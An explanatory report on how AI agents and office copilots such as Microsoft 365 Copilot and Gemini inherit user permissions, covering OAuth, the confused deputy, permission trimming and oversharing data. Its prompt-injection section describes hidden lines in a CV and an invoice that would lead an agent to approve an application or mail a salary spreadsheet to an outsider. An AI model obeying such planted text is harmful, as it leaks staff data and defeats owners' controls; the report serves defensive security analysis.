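# Identity and access governance for AI agents, including copilots that inherit user permissions

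## How software comes to act with a person's permissions

Identity and access management is the part of computer security that determines who may use which of an organisation's files, mailboxes and systems. Governance means reviewing those permissions, removing stale ones, and keeping someone accountable for each account. Both practices first developed to manage employees and fairly predictable programs. Organisations now also have to apply them to AI agents, software in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching files or sending mail, and carries them out through tools.

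Every agent acts under an identity and with a set of permissions. A platform copilot, an assistant that a supplier builds into its office suite or business application, usually works with the permissions of the person using it. A custom agent, which an organisation builds for itself in a low-code tool or in code, works under whatever identity its builder configures, which may be the user's, the builder's or the agent's own. Many problems with agents' access depend on this choice, and the mechanisms behind it existed before agents did.

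### Identities and permission lists

Much of the vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Authenticating means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing means granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is anything a system can grant permissions to, such as a person, a program or, now, an agent. Saltzer and Schroeder also call it the unit of accountability, which fits, since a log of who did what can't distinguish between actors that share a principal. They picture a wall around each protected object, with a guarded door. The guard has to know who may enter, and visitors need a reliable way to prove who they are.

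An access control list specifies which principals may use a particular object. Listing people individually is tedious in a company of any size, so administrators put people into groups and list the groups. A role bundles the permissions that go with a function, such as managing an organisation's applications. Real systems mix these methods. According to Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access*, Entra ID (the directory in which Microsoft's business customers keep their accounts) lets a user delete an organisation's application if she holds a suitable administrator role or owns the application. SharePoint, the file store, checks for owner or reader rights over the file.

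It is hard to know what somebody can reach, because a user who lacks access to a file may be able to change the list that controls it. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example of a user called O'Hara and a file X, a full check covers whether O'Hara has access to X, whether O'Hara can change the access list for X, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

Programs also need identities. A nightly backup runs with no user present, so an administrator gives it a service account, which belongs to the program and has its own secret and permissions. Microsoft recommends access without a user for background services and for jobs whose data can't be limited to one person.

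### Tokens, scopes and consent

A program that works for a particular person raises a different problem. Someone who wanted a printing website to fetch her pictures from a photo-sharing site used to give the printing site her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The printing site has to store the password, typically in readable form, and it gets full access to the account with no time limit. The owner can cut off one site only by changing the password, which cuts off every other site that uses it. A break-in at any of these sites exposes the whole account.

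OAuth, the internet standard that Hardt edited, replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a particular scope and lifetime. It distinguishes the resource owner (here the woman with the photos), the client (the printing site), the resource server that holds the photos, and an authorization server that issues tokens. The usual sequence runs like this:

1. The client sends her browser to the authorization server with a list of the scopes it wants.
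2. She signs in there, so the client never sees her password, and approves or refuses.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code, which should expire within ten minutes.
4. The client presents the code, with proof of its own identity if it has credentials, and receives an access token.
5. The client attaches the token to each request, and the resource server checks it before answering.

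The client may also receive a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope. One approval can therefore last well beyond the session in which the person gave it. In OAuth's client credentials grant, a program authenticates as itself, with no person taking part, and gets a token for resources that someone arranged for it to access beforehand. In OAuth terms, this is usually how a service account works.

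A scope is a named limit on what a token lets software do, such as reading files. OAuth has no fixed list of scopes, so each supplier defines its own, and they can be fine or very coarse. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft revision due to go to the standards body's steering group in December 2026, says the client's token should carry fewer privileges than the user has. It also defines the bearer token, which works for anyone who gets hold of it.

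A token in effect stores an earlier access decision. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every access to every object checked, and were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check. OAuth tokens have short lifetimes to limit the risk that a stored decision is out of date. In Microsoft's arrangement, the token stores only part of the decision, the scopes, and the file store looks up the user's own rights when the call arrives.

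Consent is the approval in step 2. On Microsoft's platform, users can often consent for their own data, but many powerful permissions require consent from an administrator, who can give it for everyone. An administrator can also turn off user consent entirely. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* explains that consent governs the application and doesn't control what a user can do. For example, when an administrator trusts an application enough to let it update every profile in the company, the people who use it gain no new power to change their colleagues' profiles.

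### Exchanging one token for another

Requests usually pass through more than one service. An assistant's front end may call a search service, which calls a file store, and a token meant for the front end should not give access to the file store. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) standardised a way to exchange one token for another. A service presents the token it received, called the subject token, and the authorization server issues a new one for the next service. In the paper's worked example, the new token lasts one minute. The authorization server's policy determines whether the new token has a narrower scope than the old one.

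Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the next service cannot tell that software is acting for them. Under delegation, the token names the user as subject and the software as actor. Actor entries can nest, so a token can record a chain of services. A service deciding on access may consider only the current actor and must treat earlier ones as information. The difference matters for agents because a file store that receives only Ana's name cannot apply a stricter rule to Ana's agent than to Ana, and its log will show that Ana opened the file even when her agent did.

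The standard does not tightly link the old token to the new one in an exchange, so revoking the original does not by itself cancel any token a service has already obtained with it.

Microsoft calls its version of this exchange the on-behalf-of flow. A first service authenticates itself, exchanges the user's token A for token B, and uses token B to call a second service. The first service cannot prompt the user during this process, so she has to consent to the whole chain of calls at sign-in, before anyone knows what she will ask of it.

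### Effective access and excess access

Set notation makes the cases easier to distinguish. Each set below lists permitted actions on particular objects, such as "read file 17" or "send mail as Ana".

- U is everything the user may do.
- S is everything the scopes granted to the software cover.
- M is everything the agent's maker may do.
- T is what the task needs.

Effective access, written E, is everything the agent can in fact reach or do once all grants and limits are combined. In the basic cases:

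- with delegated access, E = U ∩ S, the actions that appear in both sets;
- with application access, E = S;
- with access through a maker's credentials, E = M ∩ S.

Excess access is E \ T, whatever lies in E but outside T.

Under Microsoft's rule for delegated access, an application can do only what both its scopes and the user's own permissions allow. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of an application that tries to open a file for a user called Alice. If the application holds the Files.Read scope for her, it can open files in her drive but not in another user's drive (the example leaves shared files aside). Without that scope, it cannot open even Alice's own files.

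Application access does not depend on what any user is allowed to do. As an application permission, Files.Read.All covers every file in the tenant, which is one organisation's own partition of Microsoft's cloud. The delegated version covers the files that the signed-in user can open, so the difference between the two depends on who that user is. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* gives the example of an application with delegated permission to update all profiles. It can update everyone's profile when an administrator uses it, but only the user's own when an ordinary employee does. An administrator's assistant can therefore come close to having application access, even though its access is formally delegated.

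Maker credentials are the stored sign-in of the person who built an agent, and the agent uses this sign-in for everyone who talks to it. The user's own permissions don't affect what the agent can access, so a new intern and the finance director get the same access through it.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company stores 2,000,000 files. Ana, a finance analyst, can open 40,000 of them. She uses 400 for her job and needs 3 for today's task, checking one supplier's invoice. Her colleague Ben has built an agent for the department. Ben can open 150,000 files, and Ana can open 25,000 of those. Everyone here can open the 3 files. The software's scope covers reading all files, except in the second row.

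| How the agent gets its access | Effective access | Files in reach | Excess over today's task | In reach, but closed to Ana herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated by Ana | U ∩ S | 40,000 | 39,997 | 0 |
| Delegated by Ana, scope covers one folder of 1,200 files she can open | U ∩ S | 1,200 | 1,197 | 0 |
| Ben's credentials | M ∩ S | 150,000 | 149,997 | 125,000 |
| Application permission | S | 2,000,000 | 1,999,997 | 1,960,000 |

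The zeros in the last column show that Ana can't use the agent to get anything she couldn't have opened herself. Delegated access guarantees this, which is valuable, but the agent can still open 39,997 files it doesn't need. If the company reduced Ana's access to only the 400 files her job uses, the excess for today's task would fall to 397. The agent would still have access to more than a hundred times as many files as it needs, because Ana's permissions cover her whole job and the agent is doing one task.

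Narrowing S helps more, but suppliers often don't offer a narrow enough scope. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that connects to GitHub with an older kind of personal token. The token's "repo" scope covers all the repositories open to the user, and the agent has roughly 40 tools for working in them, including 16 that can make changes. With a scope that wide, U ∩ S is nearly the same as U for repositories.

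File counts are a crude measure. One salary spreadsheet may matter more than ten thousand canteen menus, and the counts leave out permissions such as the right to send mail. The formulas also count only direct access. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent that cannot access some sensitive data may still have authority to approve another principal's access, or may influence a second agent that can read it. This is the O'Hara problem again, so the numbers in the table are best read as minimums.

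### Least privilege, and why people have too much

The principle of least privilege is the standard for judging whether permissions are excessive. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. They gave the military need-to-know rule as an example. They thought their design principles served best as warnings that a design deserves a second look, and did not present least privilege as an absolute rule.

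In practice, permissions are far broader than least privilege would allow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of accounts across several clouds, in which identities used 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, of which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. The vendor's figure deserves some caution because vendors in this field sell products to reduce excess permissions, but the GitHub study also found widespread excess. According to the paper, the excess persists because the people who hold it mostly never use it.

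The other reason is the work of managing permissions. Least privilege for each separate task has been the ideal since 1975, but *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that enterprises settled for roles because no one could reissue a person's permissions for every task. That was a reasonable compromise for Ana, who has neither the time nor much motive to go through the 39,600 files her job does not use. It looks worse for an agent that searches everything it can reach to answer each question.

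Inheriting a user's permissions can still be sensible. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats inheritance as something a good design should support, because it lets an employee's assistant use the employee's document rights without anyone rebuilding the organisation's access rules. The alternative is to write and maintain a separate set of permissions for every agent.

### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse authority that it properly holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. The staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named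 the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy finds nobody obvious to blame. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when someone added the licence. The underlying fault was that the compiler held authority from both its invoker and its licence, and had no way to keep the two apart. In the notation above, its effective access was the union of the user's rights and its own, whereas delegated access is the intersection. Using the intersection would have protected the billing file, but it would not have been a complete fix, because it would also have stopped the compiler from writing the statistics, which the user had no right to write.

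Tymshare first added a system call that let the program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and authorize its use. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file without already having that ticket.

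An office agent that runs on application permissions or on Ben's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds authority that the person talking to it lacks, and that person decides what it fetches. Delegated access stops Ana from using the agent to exceed her own permissions, but it still leaves a way for people who aren't using the agent to exploit its authority.

### Programs that take instructions from what they read

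In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or email that the agent later retrieves, and never interacts with the agent directly.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. Older attacks that pass data off as commands can be prevented. For example, a database can receive commands and data separately, so it never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks there may never be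 a full fix. Designers can still reduce the risk, above all by limiting what a confused model can do.

In conventional software, developers fix the sequence of steps beforehand. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) says that agents can instead decide their workflow and actions as they run, depending on the task and the input. Microsoft advises developers to know which interfaces their application calls and to request only the permissions those calls need. For example, an application with no code that updates profiles should not request permission to update them. This advice relies on the steps being fixed, so the builder of a general-purpose agent cannot follow it very far, because the list of calls does not exist until someone gives the agent a task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual result, which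 is that developers are tempted to supply a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

Suppose the supplier in Ana's invoice example, or someone posing as the supplier, has hidden a line in the invoice telling the agent to find the salary spreadsheet and mail it to an outside address. Ana is allowed to open that spreadsheet and to send mail. The agent's scopes cover both actions, and its token is valid. If the model treats the line as an instruction, every check in U ∩ S passes, because those checks establish whose authority the agent is using but not who originated the request.

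*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the rule that this breaks: "Context informs; grants authorize." What an agent reads may shape how it does its work but should never widen what it is allowed to do. One way to enforce the rule is to limit an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, an idea David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. This limit would stop the salary theft, but it would also stop the agent from doing its task, which was to compare the invoice with Ana's ledger, because the supplier has no right to see the ledger.

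## From 2023: office assistants that read with their user's permissions

Microsoft launched Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2023 as an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office applications. It uses delegated access to an organisation's files, mail and chats to answer questions and draft text. Microsoft (2023) told customers in August that Copilot shows people only what they can already open and does not change anyone's permissions. Copilot runs inside a service that holds the whole organisation's data, but Microsoft still describes its access as "always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions".

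### The path of one prompt

Suppose Ana, the finance analyst from the earlier example, is writing a letter in Word and asks Copilot what the company agreed with a supplier about late payment. As Microsoft describes the process, her request goes through these steps:

1. Word sends the prompt to Copilot's orchestrator, the program that coordinates the other steps.
2. The orchestrator looks for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the interface by which programs reach an organisation's mail, files, chats and calendars, and through a semantic index, which finds passages by meaning.
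3. The search returns only material that Ana may view, a step known as permission trimming.
4. The orchestrator adds this material to her prompt, which Microsoft calls grounding, and sends the result to a language model.
5. The model writes an answer, and the orchestrator consults Graph and the index again for post-processing.
6. Copilot returns the answer to Word, with any command for the application, and keeps the prompt and answer in Ana's history.

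Microsoft stores prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, where investigators at the user's company can search them. This history includes citations to the material used for each answer.

The semantic index represents pieces of text as vectors (lists of numbers) and places texts with similar meanings close together. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also picks up words such as "elated" and "amazed". One index covers text from SharePoint files across the organisation, and each user also has an index of their own mailbox and the documents they work with. The organisation-wide index therefore contains entries for files that Ana can't open, and keeping them from her depends on the trimming at each search.

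Ordinary access-control code, not the language model, enforces these permissions by deciding what enters the prompt. Ana can't get at a closed salary file by wording her question cleverly, because the model never receives the file's text. This is much safer than giving a model broad access and instructing it not to reveal restricted files, but it doesn't protect a file whose permissions mistakenly include Ana.

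Copilot's search also covers somewhat less than Ana could open by hand. The index leaves out shared mailboxes and mailboxes that a colleague has delegated to her. A file shared through a company-wide link enters Ana's index only after she opens the link. The 40,000 files in the earlier table are therefore an upper limit on what a search could use.

Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes Copilot Chat, a more basic product that uses the same orchestrator but doesn't search the organisation's files. Ana has to paste in text, upload a file, open an intranet page in the browser beside it, or use an agent that has its own company data. If she uploads only the three files she needs to check an invoice, there is no excess access. But she has to know which files those are, and finding them for her is a large part of what the paid product does.

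### Sign-in rules, labels and encryption

Microsoft applies a user's multifactor sign-in requirements and Conditional Access policies to Copilot as well. Conditional Access policies make access depend on circumstances such as whether the device meets the company's security rules.

Restrictions on individual files carry over too, with exceptions. A sensitivity label marks a file as, for example, confidential, and can also encrypt it and set what each reader may do with it. The VIEW right lets a reader open the file, and EXTRACT lets her copy text from it. Microsoft generally requires both before Copilot can use the text of an encrypted file, which makes sense because a summary is a kind of copy. If Ana has only VIEW, Copilot may give her a link to the file but can't summarise it, and she can't use Copilot in the application while the file is open. An administrator can also limit Copilot to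 links for labelled files, encrypted or not, with a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule about where sensitive content may go.

Copilot cannot always use files that its user can read. It has no access to files under Double Key Encryption, Microsoft's scheme for the most sensitive data. If a file's author personally chose who may read it, Copilot can generally use the file only while the user has it open or when the user names it directly.

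The exceptions that loosen the rules are more worrying for an administrator:

- A label on a Teams team or a SharePoint site doesn't pass to the items inside it, so a summary of chats from a team labelled "Confidential" shows no label.
- Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.
- If someone encrypted a file separately from its label and granted VIEW without EXTRACT, Copilot's chat can return the text anyway.
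- Copilot in the Edge browser can use encrypted content from the open tab without the EXTRACT right, unless the company also applies DLP in Edge.

In the last two cases, Copilot extracts text for a user who is allowed to read it but not copy it. The common claim that Copilot can do only what its user can do is therefore slightly too strong, even when everything works as documented. One of the label controls also failed in 2026, as the next section describes.

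### Answers that other people see

The formula U ∩ S describes what an assistant can do for one user. It is less reassuring when other people see the result.

Channel Agent, an assistant for shared channels in Teams, uses the channel's files, messages and meetings to answer questions. Microsoft checks whether the person asking has the EXTRACT right to a file, but not whether the channel's other members do. If Ana has that right and asks about a restricted budget, the agent can post a summary where colleagues who aren't allowed to open the file can read it. Ana gets a warning about this risk. Administrators can turn the agent off, but they can't use a DLP policy to stop it from summarising particular labelled files, as they can with Copilot.

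Sharing a Copilot notebook, which collects files for Copilot to work from, can change the permissions on those files. According to Microsoft's *Overview of Copilot Pages and Copilot Notebooks permissions*, anyone a user shares a notebook with gains access to all the files it references. The system grants this access automatically where it can, although some files may stay restricted. Each person's chats remain private, and users can't share notebooks outside the organisation.

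Suppose Ana puts forty supplier contracts in a notebook and shares it with an intern who needs a figure from one of them. If Ana is entitled to share the contracts, she stays within her permissions, but the intern can now open all forty. This is a modern form of the O'Hara problem from the previous section. Microsoft (2026) is turning notebooks into Copilot Workspaces, shared spaces for whole teams, with new features due worldwide in December 2026. If the sharing rule stays the same, it will affect more people.

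### Google's assistant, and assistants from outside the suite

Google follows the same rule in Workspace, its office suite. *What controls Gemini’s access to Workspace data* says that the Gemini assistant has the same access as its user, apart from a few limits. Google launched the search behind it, Workspace Intelligence, in April 2026 (*Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls*, 2026). It plans a search across mail, documents, chats and calendars, can search again if the first results are insufficient, and favours files the user has recently been reading. Google's *Workspace Intelligence* gives the example of a search for "Q3 revenue projections" that finds a document called "Fall Financial Estimates". Gemini can't retrieve a file that the user couldn't find by searching.

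| | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini in Workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' mailboxes | The semantic index omits shared and delegated mailboxes | No access to delegated inboxes |
| Files the user may read but not copy | Usually a link, but no summary | No access if the owner bars download, copying and printing |
| Strongest encryption | No access under Double Key Encryption | No access under client-side encryption |
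| Limits on search | Administrators can exclude a SharePoint site but can't turn off the index | Administrators can turn off Gmail, Drive, Calendar or Chat as sources |
| Notebooks | Sharing one opens its files to others where possible | Gemini Notebook stores its own copies of files |

Excluding a SharePoint site removes it from both the semantic index and employees' ordinary search, although Microsoft has since added other controls, which the next section covers. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* describes switches that affect only the AI features and that an administrator can set for a single department. With Drive turned off as a source, Gemini stops searching for files there but can still use one that the user names or has open. This resembles the basic Copilot Chat and brings access closer to what the task needs. The switches don't cover the separate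 Gemini app, which has its own settings. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) explains that Google also put usage reports and security settings for AI in one place in May 2026.

By default, Google stops Gemini from drawing on the company's other Drive files and Gmail while a user works in a document that people outside the organisation can open or that someone outside created. The user can override this. The limit addresses the same weakness as the Channel Agent example, where a user's own permissions don't reliably show what her readers should see.

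Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, has a different problem from Copilot's notebooks. It copies each file that a user adds from Drive, and the organisation's file-sharing settings don't apply to the copy. If the owner later withdraws Ana's access to the original, she presumably keeps the copy.

Some organisations connect another supplier's assistant to their Microsoft files. Microsoft tested Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise in May 2026 for its paper *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*. It used the same prompt to ask each assistant for a summary of a particular SharePoint file, and varied the protection on the file. Microsoft sells Copilot and wrote the paper to warn customers about the other products, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion.

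Even so, none of the four competitors could read an ordinary file that the user couldn't open. The one leak was at a site restricted to certain groups, where Claude Enterprise gave a user outside those groups a high-level summary based on search metadata.

Labels and encryption carried over less well:

- With a spreadsheet open whose label withheld EXTRACT, the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins for Excel summarised it anyway. Copilot did not.
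- With an encrypted file that the user was entitled to read, Copilot could use it and the other three could not decrypt it.
- With a DLP policy that blocked Copilot from a file, the other three still read it. The testers had written this policy for Copilot, so the result shows only that a rule for one assistant doesn't restrain the others.

SharePoint checks the user's permissions before it releases a file to any assistant. A rule about what software may do with the text afterwards works only if that software applies it. Some outside assistants also keep their own copies of the files, with permissions from the last synchronisation, which may be out of date. The same problem arises with custom agents.

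### The case for inheriting permissions

The main attraction is that an organisation doesn't have to build a second permission system. When Microsoft extended its Copilot Cowork agent to the US government cloud in November 2026, it promised agencies that they could keep their existing identity and permission controls, with "no new trust model to adopt". Changes to a user's permissions also apply to Copilot without extra work. If Ana moves to another department and loses access to the finance files, Copilot can no longer read them when it works for her.

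The other claim, that inheritance gives nobody new access, is true of permissions, apart from the exceptions above, but less true of what people come across. Before Copilot, Ana would have found a stray salary file only if she knew where to look or guessed the right search term. A semantic search can bring it up when she asks a loosely related question. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes Copilot as "a search engine for everything they technically have access to" and blames the oversharing on years of neglected permissions.

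Petri is right about the cause. Hiding a file in an obscure folder was never reliable protection, since a determined employee could have gone looking for it. But exposure also depends on how hard a file is to find, and the assistant makes files much easier to find. An organisation can therefore face a larger risk after installing Copilot even if no permissions have changed. In about 2024, Microsoft was already telling customers that it was important to use SharePoint's permissions to give the right people the right access. That is fair advice, but it leaves customers with a large job that Copilot makes more urgent.

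The claim about a second permission system has also weakened as the products have grown. EXTRACT checks, DLP policies for Copilot, Google's source switches and its rule for externally shared documents all restrict the assistant more than its user. If L is what these limits allow, effective access becomes E = U ∩ S ∩ L, and somebody has to maintain L. The limits exist because people should be able to open some files that an assistant shouldn't use, or shouldn't use in front of others.

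Inheriting the user's permissions is still a sensible starting point, but it protects files only as well as those permissions do. If a careless setting gave Ana access to the salary folder in 2019 and nobody has removed it, Copilot will use that folder for her today.

### When the assistant can send and change things

Copilot's chat produces answers and drafts and leaves the user to decide what to do with them, while Copilot Cowork carries out the work itself. Cowork became generally available on 16 June 2026 after three months in preview, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026). Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, describes a new start screen that may recommend Cowork for a chat request and transfers the task if the user agrees.

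Cowork can send email, post in Teams, schedule meetings, and create and edit files. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, it "inherits your permissions", so the rule for these actions is the same as for reading. But while Ana can catch a wrong answer from Copilot before it affects anyone else, she can't do that with a mistaken email that Cowork has already sent. The invoice attack in the previous section relied on an agent that could both read files and send mail, and U ∩ S has no term for the recipient. Editing can also damage records that other people rely on.

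Microsoft's main safeguard is user approval. Cowork shows a preview before a sensitive action and waits for the user to approve it. In the invoice attack, Ana would see an email to an unfamiliar address with the salary spreadsheet attached, and could cancel it. But she can also choose "Don't ask again", which skips the prompt for similar actions in the rest of that conversation. If she had chosen this for an earlier routine email, Cowork might send the spreadsheet without showing her a preview. Microsoft's *Use Cowork*, in instructions from the preview period, also describes an "Approve All" button for several pending actions.

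Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork presents the approval system as a guarantee that nothing irreversible happens without explicit consent. That is true only if one general approval counts as consent to every later email in the conversation. Approval also depends on the user being present, but Cowork can run prompts on a schedule, such as every morning at nine. A user who schedules a prompt can run it immediately and watch, or let it first run at the scheduled time, when they may be away.

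Microsoft also withholds some of the user's powers from Cowork. It can't delete files or folders in OneDrive or SharePoint, even if Ana can. According to the application card, it also can't read encrypted files, although Microsoft's compliance guidance describes the usual VIEW and EXTRACT checks for Cowork. The ban on deletion prevents one kind of irreversible mistake without anyone having to review Ana's permissions or read an approval prompt correctly.

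Google describes a more automatic check for Gemini, which can create and edit calendar events. In Google's example, it schedules a follow-up meeting and writes a summary into the invitation. Before performing an action, Gemini checks for malicious content and suspicious activity. If it finds any, it notifies the user and either leaves out the content or blocks the action. This works even if the user doesn't read a preview carefully, provided the system recognises the attack.

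Cowork can also act outside Microsoft 365 by completing tasks in the Edge browser on the user's own device, using sites where the user has already signed in. Microsoft points out that it uses only the access the user already has. On an outside website, though, the agent may be using Ana's ordinary session instead of a token with a narrow scope, and the site may be unable to tell her agent from Ana. In the earlier notation, S then covers nearly everything she can do on that site, such as paying a bill or changing an account. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* tells users that they are responsible for whatever Copilot does on their behalf.

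## From 2023: overshared files and the attempts to contain them

Few companies were ready for Copilot in 2023. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, recalls "an unmanaged jungle" of permissions and many inactive sites when Microsoft announced the product. As a result, oversharing was widespread, meaning that more people could access content than its owner intended or than needed it for their work.

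### How files become overshared

In SharePoint, a file normally inherits its permissions from its folder, the folder from its document library, and the library from its site. Microsoft traces oversharing to breaks in this inheritance, sites' privacy settings, sharing links, and groups that include almost everyone.

SharePoint has a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", which contains every employee. A site owner who wants all staff to see the holiday calendar can add this one group. New hires join the group automatically, so a site's audience may grow from 200 people to 2,000 without anyone changing a setting. Making a team public in Microsoft Teams has a similar effect, because any colleague can then open its files.

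Links are even easier to create. An organisation-wide link lets any colleague who has it open the file, and an "Anyone" link also lets people outside the company open it without signing in. The sender doesn't have to list recipients for either type, and the links may keep working long after the project ends.

Broken inheritance is harder to notice. Suppose Ana's company ran an open budgeting exercise in 2019, and someone gave one folder on the finance site its own permissions so that all staff could read it. The folder no longer inherits the site's permissions, so when an administrator later restricts the site to the finance team, the folder stays open. If a colleague then saves a salary spreadsheet there, the spreadsheet inherits the folder's permissions and the whole company can read it. The colleague sees only a folder on the finance site and has no particular reason to check who has access.

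Group memberships also pile up, because people keep their old groups when they change jobs. Varonis' *State of Data Security Report* (2025) counted more than 31,000 stale permissions in the average organisation, and found that 88% of organisations still had enabled accounts belonging to former employees or contractors. Once the person who created a folder has left, there may be nobody who knows who should have access to it.

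Mistakes that give too many people access to a file tend to last longer than mistakes that shut people out, because 5,000 people who can open a file they don't need have no reason to complain. When Ana can't open a file she needs, she complains the same morning and somebody gives her access.

### Why obscurity stopped working

For a long time, overshared files did less harm than one might expect. The expected number of employees who find such a file in a given year is the number who can open it multiplied by the chance that any one of them comes across it. In a hypothetical company where 5,000 employees can open a file that should be closed to them, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across it in a year, one person finds it every two years on average. If better search raises that chance to 1 in 200, about 25 people find it every year, even though the same number have access.

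Effort helped keep p low. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who argues that enterprise permission systems were built on the assumption that "enough friction would deter overly curious humans". Software can go through hundreds of folders in seconds, while a person who has to open them by hand gets bored and stops.

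Copilot can also show overshared files to people who aren't looking for them. In the sketch behind John's article, a fictional employee named Brenda asks Copilot to help write her goals for the first quarter. It finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February.

A company can therefore reduce N by removing access from people who shouldn't have it, or reduce p by making the files harder for the assistant to find. Each available control does one or the other, and they fail in different ways.

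### Counts of exposed files

Varonis, Concentric AI (*Data Risk Report*, 2025) and Cyera (*Announcing the Copilot Risk Report*, 2026) have published measurements of how much data is overshared, based on scans of real systems. Scans are better evidence than questionnaires, but all three companies sell products for finding or fixing the exposure they report.

| Vendor | What it scanned | What it found open |
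|---|---|---|
| Varonis | 1,000 organisations | Sensitive files open to all employees in 90% of organisations; more than 25,000 such folders on average |
| Concentric AI | A selection of its customers, January to June 2025 | Sensitive information in 57% of records shared organisation-wide |
| Cyera | "Hundreds" of Microsoft 365 environments | More than 23,000 sensitive files open to every employee in a typical environment |

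The similar figures in the first and last rows measure different things. Varonis counted folders, each of which can hold thousands of files, while Cyera counted files. Cyera gives no method. Varonis describes the industries and countries it covered but not how it chose the organisations. It offers free risk assessments to prospective customers, and if the data came from those, companies that already suspected a problem are probably overrepresented.

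Concentric is more open about its method, which has a serious flaw. It left out values below 1,000 because it assumed the customer had already fixed the problem. If one company has no exposed records and another has 4 million, the true average is 2 million, but this rule gives 4 million. The 57% figure is the proportion of records shared organisation-wide that were sensitive. Concentric reverses this at one point, writing that some industries shared more than half of their sensitive records organisation-wide, which is a much stronger claim. A company could share 100 records organisation-wide, 57 of them sensitive, and hold another 10,000 sensitive records that it shares with hardly anyone.

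An organisation-wide link makes a file available to a user's Copilot only after that user opens the link. Counts of these links therefore measure what people could reach, but overstate what Copilot's search would find for them.

Concentric reports that Copilot accessed almost 3 million sensitive records per organisation in half a year. The same organisations averaged a little over 3,000 interactions with Copilot, or roughly 1,000 sensitive records per interaction. Typical answers are unlikely to have drawn on that many, so "accessed" probably covers much more than content that reached a user. Varonis has a weaker statistic, calculating that 2,000 employees entering 20 prompts a day create 200,000 "chances" of exposure in a working week, but this is just the number of prompts.

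It still seems likely that most large organisations have a lot of sensitive material open to all staff, since three vendors with separate data found this and the mechanisms above would produce it. The exact figures don't deserve much weight, and none measures whether an employee read the material and harm followed.

### Reports of harm

There is much less evidence of actual harm. Bargury told Fortune that Zenity had seen "many cases" in which agents revealed material information to employees who should not have had access to it. The article gives no number, company or date for these cases. Zenity, which raised $125 million in August 2026, sells software for monitoring agents, so Bargury is well placed to see such incidents but also has a commercial reason to stress them.

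ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders in North America and Europe. According to HCAMag's *AI governance gap exposes sensitive Microsoft 365 data*, 29% of organisations said that AI tools had already surfaced sensitive internal data that should not have been accessible, and another 8% didn't know. This is the best sign that such exposure happens in practice, but a "yes" could cover anything from an intern seeing an old budget to a leaked list of redundancies.

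In the same survey, 93% said they were confident that their governance was ready for AI, so at least 22% of respondents reported both confidence and an incident. Some of them may have fixed the problem since, and others may not know how their permissions are set.

Harm might go unreported because an employee who learns a colleague's salary from Copilot has little reason to tell the IT department, and a company that hears about it has little reason to tell the press. The lack of named cases is therefore weak evidence that the problem is rare. Without such cases, nobody can yet say how often an overshared file leads to a dispute, a lost deal or a breach of privacy law.

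### Delayed rollouts

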